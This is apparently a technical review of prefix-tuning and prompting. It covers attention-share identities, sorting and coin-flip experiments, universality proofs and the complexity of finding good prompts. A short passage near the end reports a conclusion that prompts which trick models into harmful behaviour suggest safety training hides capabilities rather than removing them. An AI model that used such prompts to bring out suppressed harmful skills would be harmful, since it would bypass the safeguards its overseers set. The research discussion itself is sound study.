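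"Prefix-Tuning" (Li and Liang, 2021) mostly tests GPT-2 on turning table entries, such as "type: coffee shop", into sentences. The output is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. On E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions, the prefix scored 69.7 and full fine-tuning 68.2. On WebNLG, which covers many topics, the prefix did slightly worse than fine-tuning on topics that had appeared in training (62.9 against 64.2) and much better on new ones (45.6 against 27.7). Fine-tuning may have damaged general knowledge that the frozen model kept. With GPT-2 Large, the gap on new topics was smaller (47.7 against 43.1).

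With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefixes beat fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average. They did worse than fine-tuning at summarising news articles with BART, a model with separate parts for reading and writing. On ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, a prefix with 2% as many parameters as the model scored 36.05, compared with 37.25 for fine-tuning. One possible reason Li and Liang list is that the articles were on average 17 times as long as the tables.

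Putting the trained vectors between the input and the output lowered the E2E score from 69.7 to at most 67.9. This may be because the causal mask lets vectors at the start change how the model represents the input, while vectors in the middle can affect only the output.

### From written prompts to trained vectors

A hard prefix consists of real tokens. A soft prefix replaces the tokens' input vectors with freely chosen ones, and the model computes the vectors at higher layers from them. Prefix-tuning chooses the vectors at every layer directly.

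Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, explain why each method in this order is more powerful than the one before. A soft prefix can copy any hard prefix by using the input vectors of its tokens, but a hard prefix can't copy every soft prefix. Prefix-tuning can copy any soft prefix by using the deeper vectors that the model would have computed from it, but a soft prefix can't copy everything that prefix-tuning can do.

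On E2E, soft prefixes of ten and twenty vectors scored 62.2 and 61.9, well below the 69.7 of full prefix-tuning. In Li and Liang's early trials, written instructions such as "summarize the following table in one sentence" failed on GPT-2 and BART, and worked only on the much larger GPT-3.

Varying a soft vector in the first position can also produce more distinct continuations than varying a hard token. A model that always picks the most probable next token produces only one continuation for each hard token placed first. Petrov and colleagues got 24,426 different continuations from the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-7B's vocabulary. By varying a single soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and their search was not exhaustive.

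Because of this order, any limit that holds for every possible prefix-tuning prefix also holds for a system prompt of the same length. A failed training run is weaker evidence of such a limit, because gradient descent may miss a good prefix, and a person may write a prompt that works better than the learned prefix.

### What a prefix does to one attention head

Petrov and colleagues derived an exact expression for the effect of a prefix on one attention head. Take a head at position i, and call everything after the prefix the content. Let C be the sum of exp(zᵢⱼ) over the content tokens that position i can read, and let S be the same sum over the prefix. Without the prefix, content token j gets the weight

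αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / C.

With the prefix, the numerator stays the same and the denominator grows to S + C. The prefix share is a = S / (S + C), so 1 − a = C / (S + C), and the new weight is (1 − a) αᵢⱼ. Every content token loses the same proportion of its weight. The head's output is then

output with prefix = (1 − a) × output without prefix + Σₚ αᵢₚ vₚ,

where the second term adds up the prefix values vₚ in proportion to the weights on them. Those weights sum to a.

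The ratio of the weights on two content tokens j and k is exp(zᵢⱼ − zᵢₖ), which doesn't depend on the prefix. If the head gives "salad" three times as much weight as "bowl", it will do so after any prefix. The prefix can draw attention away from both words, but it can't make this head give "bowl" more weight than "salad".

The derivation assumes that the prefix leaves the content's queries, keys and values unchanged, which is true in the first attention layer. The prefix shifts the content to later positions, but this makes no difference in models that use relative positions, such as LLaMA. Petrov and colleagues checked the result on a first-layer head of LLaMA with a one-vector prefix. After they rescaled the attention weights on the content to sum to 1, the weights matched those computed without the prefix.

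A prefix of one vector always pushes the head's output toward the same value, and the content determines only how strongly. With n vectors, the push can vary within a space of up to n dimensions, depending on which vectors the query matches. Trained prefixes may use little of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix on GPT-2 to classify emotions. The first layer divided its attention among the ten positions in almost the same way for every input. The third layer's attention varied more, mainly at three positions.

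They suggest that each vector must produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that pushes the output in a useful direction, and that these requirements conflict. The conflict arises only when the model computes the key and value from the same vector. Li and Liang's method avoids it by setting keys and values separately.

### Prefix and content compete for attention

The prefix share depends on the number of tokens as well as on their scores. Suppose that 50 prefix tokens each score 2 and 500 content tokens each score 0. Then

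a = 50e² / (50e² + 500) ≈ 369 / 869 ≈ 0.42.

The head's output is 58% of what it would have been without the prefix, plus 42% of the average prefix value. With 5,000 content tokens, the prefix's share falls to 369 / 5,369 ≈ 7%. Restoring it to 42% would take ten times as many prefix tokens, or prefix scores higher by ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

An attention sink lowers both shares but makes them less sensitive to length. Suppose the content also includes a start token with a score of 7.6, which gets about as much attention weight as 2,000 tokens with a score of 0. The share is then 0.13 with 500 other content tokens and 0.05 with 5,000.

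Despite this arithmetic, a prefix can still have a large effect on a long input. Scores in real heads vary widely, and one well-matched token can outweigh thousands of others. A single prefix token with a score of 10 would get 0.82 of the attention against 5,000 content tokens with a score of 0. Even a small share of attention can have a large effect if later layers respond strongly to the direction of the prefix's values. The prefix can also influence a head indirectly, through content tokens that attended to it in earlier layers.

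### Sorting numbers in the other direction

Petrov and colleagues tested the limit with a model that had one layer and one attention head. They trained it on random sequences of ten digits from 0 to 7, each followed by the same digits in ascending order, and it learned to sort 91% of test sequences without an error. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, averaged over ten runs, while a trained prefix of one vector reached 0%.

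The prefix couldn't produce the new skill, and it also reduced the model's accuracy on the old one, ascending order, to 0%.

The attention weights show why. When the original model began its answer, its head attended to the smallest digits. Fine-tuning changed the weights that produce queries and keys, so the head attended to the largest digits instead. The prefix took some of the attention, but the head still attended more to the zeros than to the other digits. The model had only one attention layer, so no later layer could correct this.

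The comparison is unequal because fine-tuning could change every weight, while the prefix had only one vector. But a longer prefix couldn't have changed the head's relative attention to the digits either, because the identity holds for prefixes of any length.

### Tasks on which prefixes worked

Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the task as one of several. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model with four heads on an equal mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to every digit and adding 2. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so the model performed each one about a quarter of the time. They also trained a 40-layer model on the same mixture and tested it on two tasks that weren't in its training data. The table gives average accuracy before and after training a prefix.

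| Model | Task | Prefix length | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | Sort up | 1 | 25% | 95% |
| 1 layer | Sort down | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| 1 layer | Add 1 | 1 | 24% | 95% |
| 1 layer | Add 2 | 1 | 22% | 98% |
| 40 layers | Sort up, then add 1 (new) | 12 | 0% | 93% |
| 40 layers | Double histogram (new) | 12 | 0% | 1% |

In the one-layer model, one head attended first to small digits, another attended first to large ones, and two attended to the digits in order. The model therefore already had the attention patterns needed for every task. Petrov and colleagues think the heads prepare all four answers in parallel and the feed-forward part then selects one. Their measurements support this. Without a prefix, the attention output at the last input position did not indicate which answer would follow, but with prefixes, the outputs formed a separate cluster for each task.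 Selecting among learned tasks also fits a Bayesian account of prompting, which *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tests with coin flips.

The two new tasks suggest how far a learned prefix can steer a frozen model. One, sorting and then adding 1, combines two skills from training. The other, the double histogram, replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A model must find equal digits and count them to do this, which none of the four training tasks required.

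Petrov and colleagues repeated the test on a four-layer model, this time comparing a 12-vector prefix with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's frozen weights. With the same number of trainable parameters, LoRA reached 92% and the prefix 0%, so neither the difficulty of the task nor the small number of trained parameters explains the prefix's failure.

One result doesn't fit the idea that prefixes only combine existing skills. In a related task, the first digit is a number N, and the model must replace every digit that occurs fewer than N times with a zero. Models with 16 and 32 layers reached about 50% with a prefix of 100 vectors, although the task also seems to require counting. Petrov and colleagues take this as a hint that their account is incomplete.

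There may be a simpler explanation. When N is 0 or 1, the correct answer is a copy of the input, and when N is 5 or more, it is nearly always a row of zeros. If the digits were equally likely, as the sorting set-up suggests, a model that followed only these two rules would be right about 60% of the time.

Longer prefixes and larger models didn't always help. A 32-layer model with a 50-vector prefix failed on three of the tasks it had been trained on, though Petrov and colleagues ran the 32-layer tests only once.

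### Attention in deeper layers

The identity says nothing definite about the second attention layer, because the prefix has already changed the vectors that reach it. Petrov and colleagues worked out a simplified case with two attention layers and nothing between them. Let tᵢ be the first layer's output at position i without a prefix, m the value of a one-vector prefix, and aᵢ its share at that position. The second layer then receives (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ + aᵢm. If the matrix H combines that layer's query and key weights, its score between positions i and j is, up to a constant factor,

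(1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) tᵢᵀHtⱼ + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) mᵀHtⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ tᵢᵀHm + aᵢaⱼ mᵀHm.

The term containing mᵀHtⱼ depends on the content token being read, so the prefix can favour some tokens over others.

A prefix can even reverse which of two tokens a head attends to more. Suppose H is the identity matrix, so that scores are plain dot products, and every prefix share is 0.5. Position i has the vector (1, 0) and can attend to token A, with the vector (1, 0), or token B, with (0.5, 1). Without a prefix, A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. A prefix with the value (0, 2) changes the vectors of i, A and B to (0.5, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 1.5). A now scores 1.25 and B scores 1.625, so the head attends more to B.

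The prefix still can't do everything fine-tuning can. In the expression above, it can raise the score of tokens with a certain property, but it can only scale the original term tᵢᵀHtⱼ, which is the only term that directly compares the content of two positions. Fine-tuning can change H itself. The double histogram depends on that comparison because it needs a rule such as "find the other tokens equal to this one". Real models have feed-forward parts and many more layers, so we can't determine from the two-layer case what a prefix can do in them.

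### Taking the prefix out of the softmax

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that fixed attention patterns explain the weakness of prefixes in shallow models but not in large ones. They trained prefixes on Llama 2 7B Chat and found clearly different attention patterns in the last layer, even after excluding the prefix and rescaling the remaining weights. This fits the two-layer calculation, but one example from each of two datasets is weak evidence about how often such changes occur.

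Wang and colleagues also compared the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-3B with and without a prefix, using a similarity measure on which identical sets score 1. A prefix of 32 vectors scored 0.824, while LoRA scored 0.998. They treat this measure as a close proxy for changes in attention. But a prefix adds its own values to the output, so the vectors would change even if the relative attention among content tokens stayed the same.

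They attribute poor results to competition inside the softmax. A prefix that takes a large share of the attention suppresses the input, while one that takes a small share has little influence. Their equation 3 expresses this trade-off but contains a misprint. It divides each prefix score by the sum over the prefix alone, so the prefix weights would always add up to 1 and the input would contribute nothing. The denominator should sum over both the prefix and the input, as in equation 2.

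Their method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, removes the competition by adding a separate term to the ordinary attention output:

output = ordinary output + φ(q)ᵀM.

q is the query, φ is a fixed function and M is a trainable matrix. The added term takes no attention away from the content, and it doesn't shrink as the input gets longer.

The main comparison used one training example per category. The tasks were to label emotions in online comments (GoEmotions), sort encyclopedia abstracts by subject (DBpedia) and answer questions about dates (from BIG-bench). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five rounds, with Llama 2 7B Chat first and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct second.

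| Task | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 5.6 / 21.2 | 36.2 / 26.8 | 45.2 / 37.3 |
| DBpedia | 61.3 / 82.0 | 90.1 / 89.5 | 92.7 / 96.9 |
| BIG-bench dates | 21.3 / 52.0 | 67.4 / 61.4 | 71.2 / 76.6 |

Across all six settings, PrefixMemory-Tuning beat LoRA by 8.1 points and prefix-tuning by 29.4. It beat LoRA+, a version of LoRA with better-chosen learning rates, by about 3.3 points.

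Plain prefix-tuning did worse than LoRA in every comparison, and parameter count doesn't seem to be the reason. With separate keys and values, a 32-vector prefix for Llama 2 7B has about 8.4 million parameters (32 vectors × 32 layers × 2 × 4,096 dimensions). LoRA with a similar count, 8.39 million, still reached 37.5% on GoEmotions.

The prefix may have been badly trained. On Llama 2, it scored 5.6% on GoEmotions and 21.3% on the date questions, close to the 3.6% and 16.7% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues list a single learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and Li and Liang had found that prefixes trained directly were very sensitive to the learning rate. So these figures may understate what prefix-tuning can do on modern models.

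PrefixMemory-Tuning also beat LoRA on mathematics. After training on 50,000 examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 60.0% with PrefixMemory-Tuning and 47.5% with LoRA on problems from a 2023 American competition. Wang and colleagues give no results for plain prefix-tuning on these problems.

The new method moves the prefix outside the softmax and also replaces its vectors with a more flexible matrix. Either change could account for the better scores, so they don't show that competition in the softmax limited prefixes. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the matrix matters, since its effect on the output spread over many more directions than a prefix's did. The method isn't an option for someone writing a system prompt, because the keys of a text prompt always compete with those of the conversation.

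### Prefixes that can compute anything

Several theoretical results show that a prefix can make a model compute almost any function if the frozen weights are suitable. These results seem to contradict the failures on sorting and counting.

In the simplest design, the soft vector serves as a lookup table. Petrov and colleagues built a small transformer that takes one soft vector and one user token and returns one token. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the vector might be (3/4, 1/4, 4/4, 2/4), which means that token 1 is answered with token 3, token 2 with token 1, and so on. The frozen weights look up the entry for the user's token and convert it into an answer. One soft vector can therefore select any of the 4⁴ = 256 possible rules, compared with at most four for one hard token.

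Later constructions cover continuous functions. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) builds a transformer for a chosen level of error. A soft prefix can then steer it to approximate, within that error, any function that doesn't change too abruptly. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that a single attention head with a trained prefix can approximate any continuous function. For functions that map whole sequences to sequences, their construction uses a number of layers proportional to the sequence length.

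These proofs use frozen weights constructed for the purpose. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that such synthetic models don't capture how pretrained ones behave. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, partly answer this objection by proving a similar result for one attention layer with random, untrained weights.

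Their construction starts from n sample points x₁, …, xₙ with known values y₁, …, yₙ. For each point, they solve a set of linear equations to find a soft vector whose score against a query x is −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h², plus a term that is the same for all points, and whose contribution to the output is yᵢ. The softmax then produces an average of the known values that gives nearer points more weight, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the function is 0 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1, and h is 0.5, a query at 0.25 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of about 2.7.

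The query also attends to itself, which would distort this average. Hsu and Lai limit this by adding a constant β to every prefix score. A β of 5, for example, raises a prefix's share of the attention from 0.5 to 0.993.

This requires a long prefix of large vectors. For functions whose slope is limited, the average squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of prefix vectors and d is the number of dimensions in which the input can vary. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many vectors when d is 1, and 64 times as many when d is 10.

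Other proofs use real tokens. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single transformer that can run any computer program written in its prompt. The program uses an alphabet of 23 tokens, and its instructions move along two tapes of zeros and ones, write to them, or jump to another instruction depending on what a tape contains. The model writes down each step and works out the current state of the tapes from this record. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, needs on the order of t log t generated steps.

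The proof depends on the written record of intermediate steps. Without it, transformers of this kind can't even tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and attention that goes only to the highest-scoring tokens.

### Why these findings are compatible

The identity restricts only how a head weighs content tokens against one another, and the universality proofs don't require changing those relative weights. In Hsu and Lai's construction, the prefix takes nearly all the attention, so the first term of the identity almost vanishes. The second term computes the function, because different queries select different prefix values. Petrov (2025) explains the single-head result the same way in *Universal In-context Approximation*, saying that the head approximates the function without altering its attention over the content.

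In Qiu and colleagues' model, the prefix affects the reply indirectly, through the steps the model writes. The model can therefore carry out a new procedure without any change to how its attention heads work, because its weights already contain the one skill all programs need, executing the next instruction.

The sorting model's single head had learned to look for small digits, and its feed-forward part had learned to turn the result into an ascending list. Its weights contained neither an interpreter nor a table reader, and a table of answers would have had to cover 8¹⁰ inputs, or about 1.07 billion. The experiment shows what training one vector achieved on those weights. The proofs establish what some prefix can do on other weights, but not whether training would find it. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) makes this last point about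 the single-head proof.

Large language models lie somewhere between these cases. They have many layers, so a prefix can redirect attention in most of them, and they can write out intermediate steps. They have also learned far more skills than a model trained on four tasks, so a prefix has much more to select and combine. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their results on small models carry over to large ones.

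They conclude that if prompts mostly bring out skills a model already has, then prompts that trick models into harmful behaviour suggest that safety training hides the skills involved rather than removing them. This is plausible for short prompts, which have little room to describe a new skill. It is less certain for a long prompt that teaches the model a procedure, since the model may be following instructions for something it had never learned to do.

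## Which behaviours a prefix can select, tested with coin flips

The sorting experiment suggests that a prefix can select among tasks a model learned in training. Probability theory offers an explanation for how this works and when it should fail. A model trained on text from many sources predicts better if it infers which source it is reading, and a prefix gives it extra evidence for that inference. Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this explanation in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), using sequences of coin flips for which they could calculate the ideal prediction at every step.

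### A prefix as evidence

A task, in this account, is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, such as the flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Each round of training picks a task at random, generates sequences from it and adjusts the network's weights to predict them better. The prior is the distribution from which training picks the tasks. The posterior is the probability of each task given the text so far. By Bayes' rule,

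P(task | text) ∝ P(text | task) × P(task).

A predictor that doesn't know the task does best by averaging the predictions for all tasks in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

The network learns this average through training, which minimises log loss. Log loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens that occur, where p is the probability the network gave to each. On average, a network's log loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by the KL divergence between their distributions over sequences. This divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another and is zero only when they are identical. A flexible enough network with enough training therefore comes to predict as if it applied Bayes' rule, and it adapts to new text without changing its weights.

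A prefix can then work perfectly if the developer wants a single task that training covered, because a long enough sequence of tokens typical of the task will concentrate the posterior on it. If the prefix fits several tasks, some error remains. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error for prompts that don't fully reveal the task.

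### Eight flips against ninety

Suppose that in training, a coin's probability of heads was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. After k heads in n flips, the ideal prediction for heads is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Without any flips, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5. A prefix of 8 flips with one head lowers it to (1 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.2. If the real coin then shows 72 heads in 90 flips, the prediction rises to 74 / 100 = 0.74. Without the prefix it would have been 73 / 92 ≈ 0.79, so the later flips have removed most of the prefix's effect.

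A longer prefix would make the prediction harder to change. With 159 heads in 798 flips, the prediction also starts at 0.2, but the same 90 flips raise it only to 232 / 890 ≈ 0.26. Coming first gives the prefix no advantage, because the formula depends only on the counts. Instructions in a system prompt may have a more lasting effect than coin flips, since post-training can teach a model to keep following them whatever comes later.

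### Six vectors for one coin

Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks on such random coins, with 100 flips per sequence. One was a transformer with a single layer of four attention heads, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. They froze the weights and searched for prefixes of length six that would make each network predict a coin with a 20% chance of heads. They tried all 64 hard prefixes and trained soft ones by gradient descent on sequences of 50 flips. They scored each prefix on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips by its regret, the extra log loss compared with always predicting a 20% chance of heads.

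No hard prefix was optimal. After a six-flip prefix, the ideal predictor can start with a heads probability of 0.125 or 0.25, but not the correct 0.2. Six flips are also weak evidence, so later flips still move the prediction. If the prefix contains one head and the coin then lands heads twice, the prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.4, although the correct probability is still 0.2.

Soft prefixes made of 128-number vectors, the form in which the networks represent tokens internally, made both networks optimal over 50 flips and only slightly worse up to 200. Soft prefixes limited to two numbers per position did not make them optimal. The larger vectors put the networks into internal states unlike those that real flips produce, so six of them can have the effect of a much longer text. Genewein and colleagues tested these prefixes only on the target coin, so we don't know how much of their effect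 would remain after 90 contrary flips.

### Why two coins are out of reach

The next target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. A good predictor has to infer which coin produced the sequence and then predict close to that coin's chance of heads. After six heads and four tails, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other, and the ideal predicted chance of heads is 0.76. A predictor trained on all possible coins gives 7 / 12 ≈ 0.58.

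No prefix of flips can turn the second predictor into the first. If θ is the coin's probability of heads, the logarithm of the posterior after k heads in n flips is, up to a constant,

k log θ + (n − k) log(1 − θ).

After k heads in n flips, the log posterior over a coin's heads probability θ has second derivative −k/θ² − (n − k)/(1 − θ)². This is always negative, so the posterior has only one peak, while the target has two. A balanced prefix puts the peak at 0.5, which matches neither coin. A prefix with mostly tails improves predictions for the 20% coin but worsens them for the other.

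In the experiments, soft prefixes improved predictions for the mixture, but neither network reached the optimum, and lengthening the prefix to 25 vectors barely helped. Retraining all the weights reached the optimum in both networks, and LoRA reached it in the transformer. The one-peak argument covers only prefixes made of real flips, so the evidence that soft prefixes fall short is experimental and limited to two small networks.

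The limit also depends on the prior. If training had used only two coins, with a one-third and a two-thirds chance of heads, a balanced prefix would leave both equally likely. Genewein and colleagues describe a training set in which every sequence starts with a program that specifies a mixture, followed by flips from that mixture, so a prefix could select any mixture by specifying it. They call this construction artificial, but ordinary text often describes something before giving examples of it. A language model might therefore be able to act on "half of these coins favour heads and half favour tails", a description that flips cannot convey to the small networks.

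A prefix may also fail because the task is new. A source that strictly alternates heads and tails counts as new, but a coin whose exact bias never came up in training doesn't, because the network can treat it like coins with similar biases. After four heads and four tails, alternating, the ideal predictor for independent flips gives heads a probability of 5 / 10, and a longer alternating prefix won't help because this predictor uses only the counts. The failure to sort in descending order fits this account. It is much harder to tell which tasks are new to a large language model, because nobody knows the full range of tasks in its training data.

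Soft prefixes made even a transformer with random, untrained weights predict almost optimally, both for random coins and for the two-coin mixture, although its predictions quickly got worse beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. They had little effect on the untrained LSTM. The Bayesian account does not explain the transformer result, because an untrained network has no learned tasks to select from. The prefix vectors must be using the transformer's structure directly, as they do in Hsu and Lai's proof about random weights. The Bayesian account therefore explains text prompts better than it explains trained vectors.

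### The best prefix may not resemble the task

*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) shows that typical examples of the desired output, which people often use as prompts, can be a poor choice even for an ideal predictor. Suppose training used only two coins, with a 20% and a 70% chance of heads, and we want predictions for the 70% coin. The best prefix is all heads, because each head multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, while each tail multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Starting from even odds, five heads give odds of 525 to 1, but four heads and a tail give only 56 to 1.

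If training had covered all possible coins, five heads would instead push the prediction to 6 / 7 ≈ 0.86, which is too high. The best prefix therefore depends on the training distribution as well as the task, and people who write prompts for language models rarely know that distribution.

In a more complex test, the networks learned from records of players of varying skill who chose repeatedly between two slot machines. The networks earned less when prompted with expert play than with the best prompts, which showed a player who explored little and mostly stuck with the better machine. Prompts of expert play had to be four times as long for the networks to earn as much.

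Wenliang and colleagues also ran a check with language models, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write prompts meant to lead into positive or negative film reviews. They measured how well each prompt helped fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 predict real reviews. The best prompt didn't always express the same sentiment as the reviews being predicted. The search rarely identified the best prompt with 250 reviews, and needed about 1,700 to identify it half the time.

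### The cost of finding the best text

There are 64 possible prefixes of six coin flips, but 10³⁰ of six tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best hard prompt is NP-hard, so, as with choosing which cache entries to keep, no known method is both efficient and right in every case. Given a transformer, a finite set of questions with required answers, and a limit on prompt length that is polynomial in the length of the longest answer, deciding whether any prompt achieves a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single question.

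The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a transformer. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. In the transformer, a variable counts as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the prompt. The model gives each answer token a high probability only if the corresponding condition holds, so a prompt that produces the answer encodes a solution to the puzzle. The result concerns guaranteed optimal prompts in the worst case, but people can still find good prompts for real models by trial and error.

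A prompt that does well on test examples may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its success rates on N random examples and on the whole population differ by at most

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

for every prompt of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of size T. For 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, keeping the difference below 10 percentage points takes about 945,000 examples. This is a worst-case guarantee over all possible prompts, and far fewer examples are enough to test a single prompt that someone wrote in advance.

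### Prompts that are too short or too long

There are fewer short prompts than long answers, so short prompts can't reliably produce every answer. With two symbols, there are 1,024 prompts of length 10 and 1,048,576 answers of length 20. A prompt can give at most two answers a probability of one half or more, so these prompts can reliably produce at most 2,048 of the answers, about 0.2%. But most of the rest are gibberish that nobody would want.

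Yu and colleagues also prove that, for any particular long answer, the prompt's effect on the average log loss per token shrinks toward zero if the prompt's length grows more slowly than a fixed power (below 1) of the answer's length. With fixed weights and a finite vocabulary, attention scores have an upper limit, so enough later tokens will dilute any prompt. Even the well-matched prefix token that outweighed 5,000 others in the earlier example would get only 0.004 of a head's attention against 5 million others.

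However, a prompt can change behaviour a lot while barely changing the average loss. If a prompt doubles the probability of each of the first ten tokens of a 10,000-token proof, the average loss falls by only 10 × ln 2 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0007, but the whole proof becomes about a thousand times as likely. A good opening may be enough to produce a good proof, since the model can attend to the opening while it writes the rest.

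Very long prompts have the opposite problem. If the prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives an answer nearly the same probability after any two questions that have the same length and last token. For 100 such questions with different answers, the average loss is therefore at least about ln 100 ≈ 4.6, the same as guessing uniformly among the 100 answers. The theorem assumes that the answers are longer than the questions. The required prompt length depends on the model, and Yu and colleagues don't estimate it for any real one. Models routinely answer one-line questions after system prompts of thousands of words, so their threshold must be higher.

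Prompts that grow in proportion to the answer's length can avoid both problems, but the proof covers only specially constructed transformers. Yu and colleagues also tested four language models on 90 problems from a mathematics competition. The table shows how many each model solved on the first attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
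| Request for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hint for the problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

This is weak evidence about length. The team made the hints by condensing the correct solutions, so the hints' content could explain the gains. The longest prompt still beat no prompt by a wide margin, which means the models often used the question to pick out the right hint. The short request produced exactly the same results as no prompt, even when the models had ten attempts, which is surprising if the replies involved random sampling.

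### Coin flips in language models

Language models don't train on neat sets of coins, so their predictions may depart from Bayes' rule. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Before seeing any flips, all the models were biased towards heads. Adding a sentence such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time" to the prompt had little effect on base models, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated chance was close to 0% or 100%. Showing the models actual flips had more effect. Three flips clearly improved the predictions, though some error remained even after 100.

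The models also gave too little weight to early flips. Gupta and colleagues switched from a 75% coin to a 25% coin after 50 flips and fitted a discount factor γ, by which each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence. Under the ordinary Bayesian formula, γ is 1. The best fit was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, an effective memory of about eight flips, and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, or about two flips. At 0.88, the prefix of eight flips in the earlier example would keep about a hundred-thousandth of its weight after 90 more flips. But the coin changed in this test, and discounting old flips is reasonable when the source may change, so the models might discount them less with a steady coin.

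The amount of attention a model gave to a stretch of flips was almost uncorrelated with how good its estimate was (R = 0.02 and −0.03 for the two coins). This is another reason not to treat a prefix's share of attention as a measure of its influence.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters one flip per conversation turn, for 100 turns, and compared their estimates with the same (k + 1) / (n + 2) formula. The estimates generally moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often overshot toward 0 or 1. The smaller models could also give noticeably different estimates when all the flips came in one prompt, although an ideal predictor would give the same estimate either way.

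A Bayesian formula can describe changes in persona too. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to answer new questions the same way. They modelled the log odds of such an answer as a starting value plus evidence that grows with the number of examples. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, whereas under Bayes' rule it would grow in proportion if the examples were independent.

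### When the prefix is a description

System prompts mostly describe a task rather than give examples of it. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats a description as a prior and calculates how many examples it is worth. In the paper's test case, the task is a hidden list of five numbers. Each example pairs an input with a noisy output computed with those numbers, and the description gives the numbers' approximate values.

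A precise description is worth 106 examples if it is certain to be about the right task, but only 4.7 if there is a 10% chance that it belongs to another task, because the predictor has no way to check whether it applies. The expected squared error is 50 without a description, 0.05 with a reliable one and 9.5 with one that is 90% reliable. After 100 examples, the unreliable description is worth 83.5 more examples, because those already seen help show whether it applies.

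Small transformers trained on such problems came close to these ideal values, but how much weight they gave descriptions depended on how reliable descriptions had been in training. Networks trained with 90% reliable descriptions still discounted them when every description was correct, and got only 60% of the possible benefit. A language model may likewise weight its system prompt according to how reliable such text was in training.

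Nguyen and colleagues also gave pretrained language models descriptions and told them how precise and reliable the descriptions were. All the models relied far too little on very precise descriptions when they answered without reasoning, but with reasoning most had nearly the same error as the ideal predictor. When one description in ten was wrong, the three models tested with reasoning also relied less on descriptions that the examples contradicted.

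## A fixed text that makes a base model act as an assistant

A base model, which has not been through post-training, may follow a question with an answer, a repetition of the question or a list of more questions. A fixed prefix can have much of the same effect as post-training, which is the clearest success of steering by prefix. The prefixes that worked consisted mainly of sample conversations.

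### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

A year before ChatGPT appeared, Askell, Bai and colleagues placed the same text before every request to Anthropic's base models (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). The text was 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations between a human and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two members of the team wrote it before they had any tests to try it on, and they did not tune it.

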